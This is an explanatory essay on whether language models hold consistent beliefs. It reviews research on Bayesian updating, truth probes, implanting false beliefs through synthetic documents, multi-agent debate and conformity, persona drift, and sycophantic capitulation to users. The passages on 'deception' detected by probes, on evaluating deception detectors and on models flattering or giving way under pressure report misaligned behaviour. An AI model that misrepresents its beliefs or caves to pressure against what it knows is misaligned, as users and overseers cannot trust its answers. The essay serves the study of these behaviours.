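Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways in which models can take in evidence. With some, the models' probabilities changed almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, while others followed what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the tasks the probabilities were used for. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was wrong to begin with, so exact reasoning from it gave worse results.

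A model can give inconsistent probabilities and still be good at its task, as people can. The inconsistency may also shrink as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that the updates of larger and more capable models came closer to what the theorem requires, although it tested only models that had not been further trained as chatbots.

The result of a test can also depend on whether it compares answers within one conversation or across several. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent. Within one conversation, the stronger models mostly kept to the rules, perhaps because they could refer back to their earlier numbers. A robot that sounds consistent throughout an interview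 may therefore be less consistent from one interview to the next.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour is not the only evidence. While a model processes a sentence, researchers can record the numbers $h$ that make up its internal state and train a small program called a probe to classify the sentence as true or false. A typical probe computes

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

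where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on sentences that people have already labelled.

The probe and the model's own answer can differ. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe of its internal state favours "no". It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and is lying. Liu and colleagues compared answers and probes for two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, and found that such cases usually have duller explanations:

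- The model answers confidently and wrongly, but the probe is unsure. They call this confabulation.
- The probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- Both are confident, and only the probe is right. They label this "deception", in quotation marks, and say that they do not mean to imply any intention.

Confident clashes were common in only one of the three sets, and the probes made many mistakes there too. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

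These models are now very old, but the warning about probes still applies. A working probe shows that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. Opinions on regulation have no agreed labels, so a tester would have to train the probe on plain facts and then apply it to "AI should be regulated" under each robot's prompt. If the singer's robot says no while the probe classifies the statement as true, the robot may be playing a part. But the probe may instead be detecting how often such sentences appear in respectable texts.

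### Beliefs that researchers put there

It is hard to check a test for beliefs when nobody knows what the model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing false beliefs, trying to instil them in models, and then measuring how deeply the models held them. The false beliefs included that cakes bake best at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

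They implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 candidates. They also edited the model's internal numbers directly, and they trained it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true.

Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deep if it does well on three criteria. It should be general, so that a model that believes in baking at 450 °F uses that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and allows for extra wear when it estimates a bakery's repair bills. It should be robust, so that the model keeps it when told to check its beliefs from first principles and when debating another model. And its internal representation should resemble that of knowledge, so that a probe trained on ordinary facts classifies it as true.

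Direct editing did badly on all three measures, while training on documents did well except for claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could point out the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law.

The results for system prompts are the most relevant to robots with personas. A prompted model used the false claim in practical tasks and in distantly related estimates, much as a believer would, and the ordinary probe marked the claim as true. But the model often abandoned the claim when it had to examine or defend it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes special training that makes models take prompted facts more seriously, but the models still abandoned the resulting beliefs when challenged in longer conversations.

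A stricter probe, trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the false claims regardless of how they were implanted. It missed only the most plausible claims implanted by training on documents. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. Their probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained an unusually high number of words expressing surprise.

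Training a model to believe a claim does not guarantee that it will believe it, either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief with the same methods as any other, and that the model may still be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

If opinions behave like these facts, a singer's prompt could make a robot oppose regulation in all 200 conversations, under every wording and in its advice to a minister, and the opposition could still be shallow. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims, and they say they left out beliefs about what ought to happen. An opinion might be easier to implant than a false law of gravity, because the model has no fact that contradicts it. It might also be harder to detect, since a model can argue for either side of a policy without saying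 anything it would mark as false.

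## What changes when language models answer one another

A robot whose system prompt makes it oppose regulation in 200 separate conversations might still drop its opposition when another robot argues back, because the other robot's words become part of the text that its own model is continuing. Desdemona and Ai-Da do not seem to have argued with each other like this, but researchers have studied many exchanges between language models without bodies.

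### A debate, round by round

The usual design comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They wanted more accurate answers, and their method works like this:

1. Several instances of a model, called agents, answer the same question separately.
2. The software copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' texts and asks for an updated response.
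3. Each agent answers again, and the exchange repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. If the agents still differ at the end, researchers usually take the majority's answer.

In one debate, two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other's working, the mistaken agent corrected the rubies but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. A round later it also answered 595. Meanwhile, the agent that had been right from the start wrote that it agreed with "the second agent", which seems to have been itself, so "I agree" in a debate transcript may not refer to another agent.

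When three copies of ChatGPT debated for two rounds, accuracy rose from a single agent's 67 per cent to 82 per cent on arithmetic, and from 77 to 85 per cent on school maths problems. A vote among three agents that never communicated scored 69 per cent on arithmetic and 81 per cent on the maths problems. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

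### Better answers, or just more agreement

An agent in a debate sees other agents' opinions but also gets a second attempt at the question, and the second attempt alone might explain the improvement. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: with no new information, with the other copies' answers, and with the other copies' answers and reasoning.

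The copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when asked again with nothing new to read. Counting every change after a debate as influence would therefore greatly overestimate that influence. Of the answers that stayed the same on re-asking, 29 per cent changed to another copy's answer once the model could see it. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority's answer was right 76.2 per cent of the time at first and 77.35 per cent of the time after the copies reconsidered alone. It was right equally often after they read each other's reasoning, which used 57 per cent more tokens.

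The 37 per cent rate is specific to GPT-4o. In the same test, without outside influence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent.

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues used longer debates and newer but small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Three copies of one model debated 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. On questions with a known answer, three rounds of debate were more accurate than a vote on the initial answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. But all three copies also settled on the same wrong answer more often than when each reconsidered alone, by 3 to 7 points depending on the model. Debate mostly enlarged existing majorities. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73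 to 83 per cent of the time.

To measure how much independence was left, Batra and colleagues calculated an effective number of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is. It is 0 if the copies err independently, which gives three effective voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, which gives one. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, there were between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies reconsidered alone.

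More capable models may conform less. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed a model in a moral discussion with three other agents and varied how many opposed it. Less capable models shifted their positions almost in proportion to the number of opponents, while more capable ones largely kept theirs even when all three agents opposed them.

### When the question is one of opinion

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Unlike exam questions, these have no right answer for a debate to converge on. The debaters were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, different GPT-5.6 models, or models from different companies (Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). At each turn, the instructions called for a friendly tone, called for a hostile one, or left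 the tone open. The model also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering. The table gives percentages for debates between two models.

| Debaters | Strongly agree when friendly | Strongly agree when hostile | Lean towards disagreeing when hostile | Turns on which a model changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92 | 17 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Models from one family | 81 | 19 | 23 | 5.2 |
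| Models from different companies | 71 | 10 | 44 | 4.8 |

The tone and the choice of debaters strongly affected whether the models expressed agreement with each other, but barely affected their answers to the survey question. Across all line-ups, including three-member debates, the final answer matched the initial one in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. When Qian privately instructed one model to oppose whatever its partner had just said, the partner changed its answer 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction. An organiser could therefore make two robots argue on stage by changing a line in their prompts, even if both gave the same answer on regulation before and after.

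This steadiness comes partly from the model's earlier answer remaining in the text. When the text contained only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 46 per cent to the option it later chose. The average rose to 93 per cent once its answer was in the text.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes. They had models from different companies take opposite sides on moral dilemmas and on whether to grant risky requests, and try to persuade each other. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 55 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet in 25 per cent.

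Geng's results probably differ from Qian's for several reasons. Geng's team used questions on which models often disagree, gave the debaters opposite sides and let them argue for longer, whereas Qian's models mostly agreed from the start and had little new to tell each other. The two studies also used different models, and comparing answers before and after a debate counts changes that would have happened if the researchers had simply asked again. Two robots that really began with opposite views on regulation would be more like Geng's debaters, so one of them might well change its answer.

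### A persona can wear off

A model that comes to agree with another may have drifted away from the persona in its instructions rather than been persuaded. Models tend to drift in this way during long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. It also cites a finding that instructions to debate make personas less stable. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) sets out one proposed explanation, that the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the prompt has less and less weight in the model's attention.

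Newer models drift too, but unevenly. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Drift also varied by subject in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), where models moved furthest from their default assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it when they helped with code or writing. A robot playing a rock singer starts some way from the default, so it might well drift back towards the assistant, and towards whatever the assistant would say about regulation.

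A tester could separate drift from persuasion by having the singer and the painter talk about touring for ten rounds, then asking the singer about regulation. If the singer now favours regulation, arguments for it did not cause the change.

### Fourteen models and a user who objects

Much of the research on disagreement concerns a model and a human user. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, wrote 210 questions in seven fields, including politics, health and law. The questions asked for facts, explanations or advice. After the model answered, a scripted user objected, for example with "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". Combining the questions with objections of different strengths gave 2,310 scenarios, and 14 models produced 32,340 replies to the objections.

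The models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, by apologising, praising or siding with them. They kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. A third of the replies contained an apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model still kept its original claim. Models apologised more often when the objection was worded more strongly, from 22.5 per cent of replies for the mildest wording to 42.4 per cent for the strongest. The results varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent.

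Another language model sorted the replies, and it often disagreed with a human expert about how much a claim had changed. The two agreed better on whether the replying model had kept the claim in some form (about 83 per cent of replies) or given it up (about 17 per cent).

The gap between manner and content may well carry over to two robots. Chat software usually has one place for the model's words and one for the user's, so another robot's speech would often be entered as the user's and could draw the same politeness. If both robots did this, each could tell the other it had a good point and then repeat the opposite view. In Qian's debates, models conceded points to each other without changing their answers, which suggests that this does happen between models.

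The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The scripted user objected once, without giving an argument and regardless of whether the answer was right, whereas another robot could offer reasons and respond to the reply. Alnasser and colleagues also told every model that it was a helpful assistant, rather than giving it a persona such as a singer who dislikes rules. The apparent source of a message matters too. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the model's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the model moved substantially towards it. Sophia's revision in Geneva is closer to the scripted-user experiments than a debate between robots would be, because a human had objected.

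### Being persuaded and giving way

Three signs distinguish being persuaded from giving way just to end an argument. A persuaded person changed her mind because of a reason, and a much worse one would not have moved her. She still holds the new view after the other person leaves, and it affects what she thinks about related matters. Researchers can look for the same signs in a language model, though few studies look for all three.

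Researchers have mostly tested whether models are sensitive to reasons. Hao and colleagues gave a model a wrong answer from another agent and varied what came with it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 20 | 23 |
| A claim that it was correct | 65 | 24 | 38 |
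| General remarks that solved nothing | 78 | 12 | 36 |
| A plausible but mistaken argument | 87 | 37 | 54 |

All three models were more likely to accept the answer when it came with an argument about the question than when it came with empty remarks, so the content made some difference. But GPT-4o accepted the answer more often with empty remarks than as a bare claim, perhaps because anything that looked like reasoning helped, while DeepSeek accepted it less often. GPT-4o's rates are unusually high because the researchers picked questions on which it seemed easy to mislead. The texts also differed in length, which may itself have had an effect.

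Other results look more like models giving way. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual rebuttal of the "sure" type changed models' answers 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for a fully reasoned one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers after a simple "Are you sure?", which gives no reason.

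*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a model gives in to pressure depends heavily on whether it can check the claim. A scripted user pressed eight models three times to accept a particular answer. By the last reply, the models had accepted a false answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked factual questions and 29.7 per cent of those about hard logic puzzles. They gave in 3.5 per cent of the time on hard puzzles they could solve when nobody pressed them, and 35.5 per cent of the time on those they couldn't. When a model gave in on a hard puzzle, then, it was usually deferring to a confident user about something it couldn't work out, rather than abandoning an answer it knew. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments were no more effective than repeating the claim.

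When the user pressed for one side of a contested policy, the models endorsed that side in 13 per cent of conversations, compared with 77 per cent when the user pressed for one option in a personal choice. Yang and colleagues attribute the low figure to training in political neutrality. A robot with no view of its own might therefore resist every argument for regulation because its developer trained it not to take sides.

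The reasons a model gives for changing its answer are not reliable evidence that it was persuaded. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65 per cent of these forced answers already matched the new one, compared with 22 per cent among agents that changed their answer without reading any messages. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the choice it appeared to explain. The agents may still have responded to the other agents' reasons, which for Qwen had about twice as much influence as their answers alone.

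There is less evidence on whether a model's concessions last. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model accepted the user's answer at some point in 16.5 per cent of conversations but in the last reply in only 13.2 per cent, so about a fifth of the concessions had disappeared while the user was still pressing. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) checks for lasting change by asking the original question again without the persuasive conversation. If the software removes that conversation from the model's text, the instance that answers has no record of the argument, whereas a person would remember it. A different answer can then only be due to chance. A better test would be to keep the conversation in the text, end the debate, change the subject and ask the question again an hour later.

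Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence on related answers, because they also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view, much as picking a vegan restaurant suggests sympathy for veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 41 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 40 per cent. When one model tried to persuade another over several rounds, stated views shifted early, while choices kept shifting as the conversation continued. These changes in choices are hard to explain as politeness. But the totals don't show whether the same debates changed both stated views and choices, and Claude's choices changed considerably more often than its stated views.

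### What an agreement is evidence of

If two people work out a sum separately and get the same result, each has a good reason to trust it. The reason is weaker if one of them looked at the other's paper. Suppose someone asks two robots, A and B, whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and they give the same answer.

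If their errors are independent, both are right in $0.8\times0.8=64$ per cent of cases and both are wrong in $0.2\times0.2=4$ per cent. They agree in 68 per cent of cases, and the shared answer is right with a probability of $64/68$, or 94 per cent. Now suppose that B simply copies A in a share $c$ of cases and otherwise answers independently. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.8\,[c+0.8(1-c)]}{0.8\,[c+0.8(1-c)]+0.2\,[c+0.2(1-c)]}$$

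| How often B copies A | How often they agree | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| In 60% of cases | 87% | 84% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

The more often B copies A, the more often the robots agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that their answer is right. If B always copies A, asking B adds no information to what A said.

Shared training text can have the same effect as copying between robots. If both robots learned their answer from the same web page in 60 per cent of cases, the calculation gives the same result, even if they have never exchanged a word. Different language models learn from overlapping texts, so it helps to know how often they make the same mistakes.

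*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

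Some of this overlap is due more to the questions than to the models, because a tempting wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's overlap with how often other models choose the same wrong option. But whatever its cause, a shared mistake is just as misleading to someone deciding how far to trust an agreement.

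Asking more models doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but it was sometimes outvoted. If 15 models erred independently and each was right 75 per cent of the time, a majority of them would be right on about 98 per cent of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory sample of 46 questions, that GPT and Claude models can confidently give the same wrong answers.

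None of these figures can be applied directly to "Should AI be regulated?" The calculation about the bridge depends on how often each robot is right, which can be measured only if somebody can check its answers. A model could build up a track record on the factual parts of the question, such as whether licensing would reduce accidents, but not on the values that also affect the answer. If two robots both call for regulation, their agreement may only reflect what their developers rewarded, or which opinion appears most often in the texts that both models learned from.
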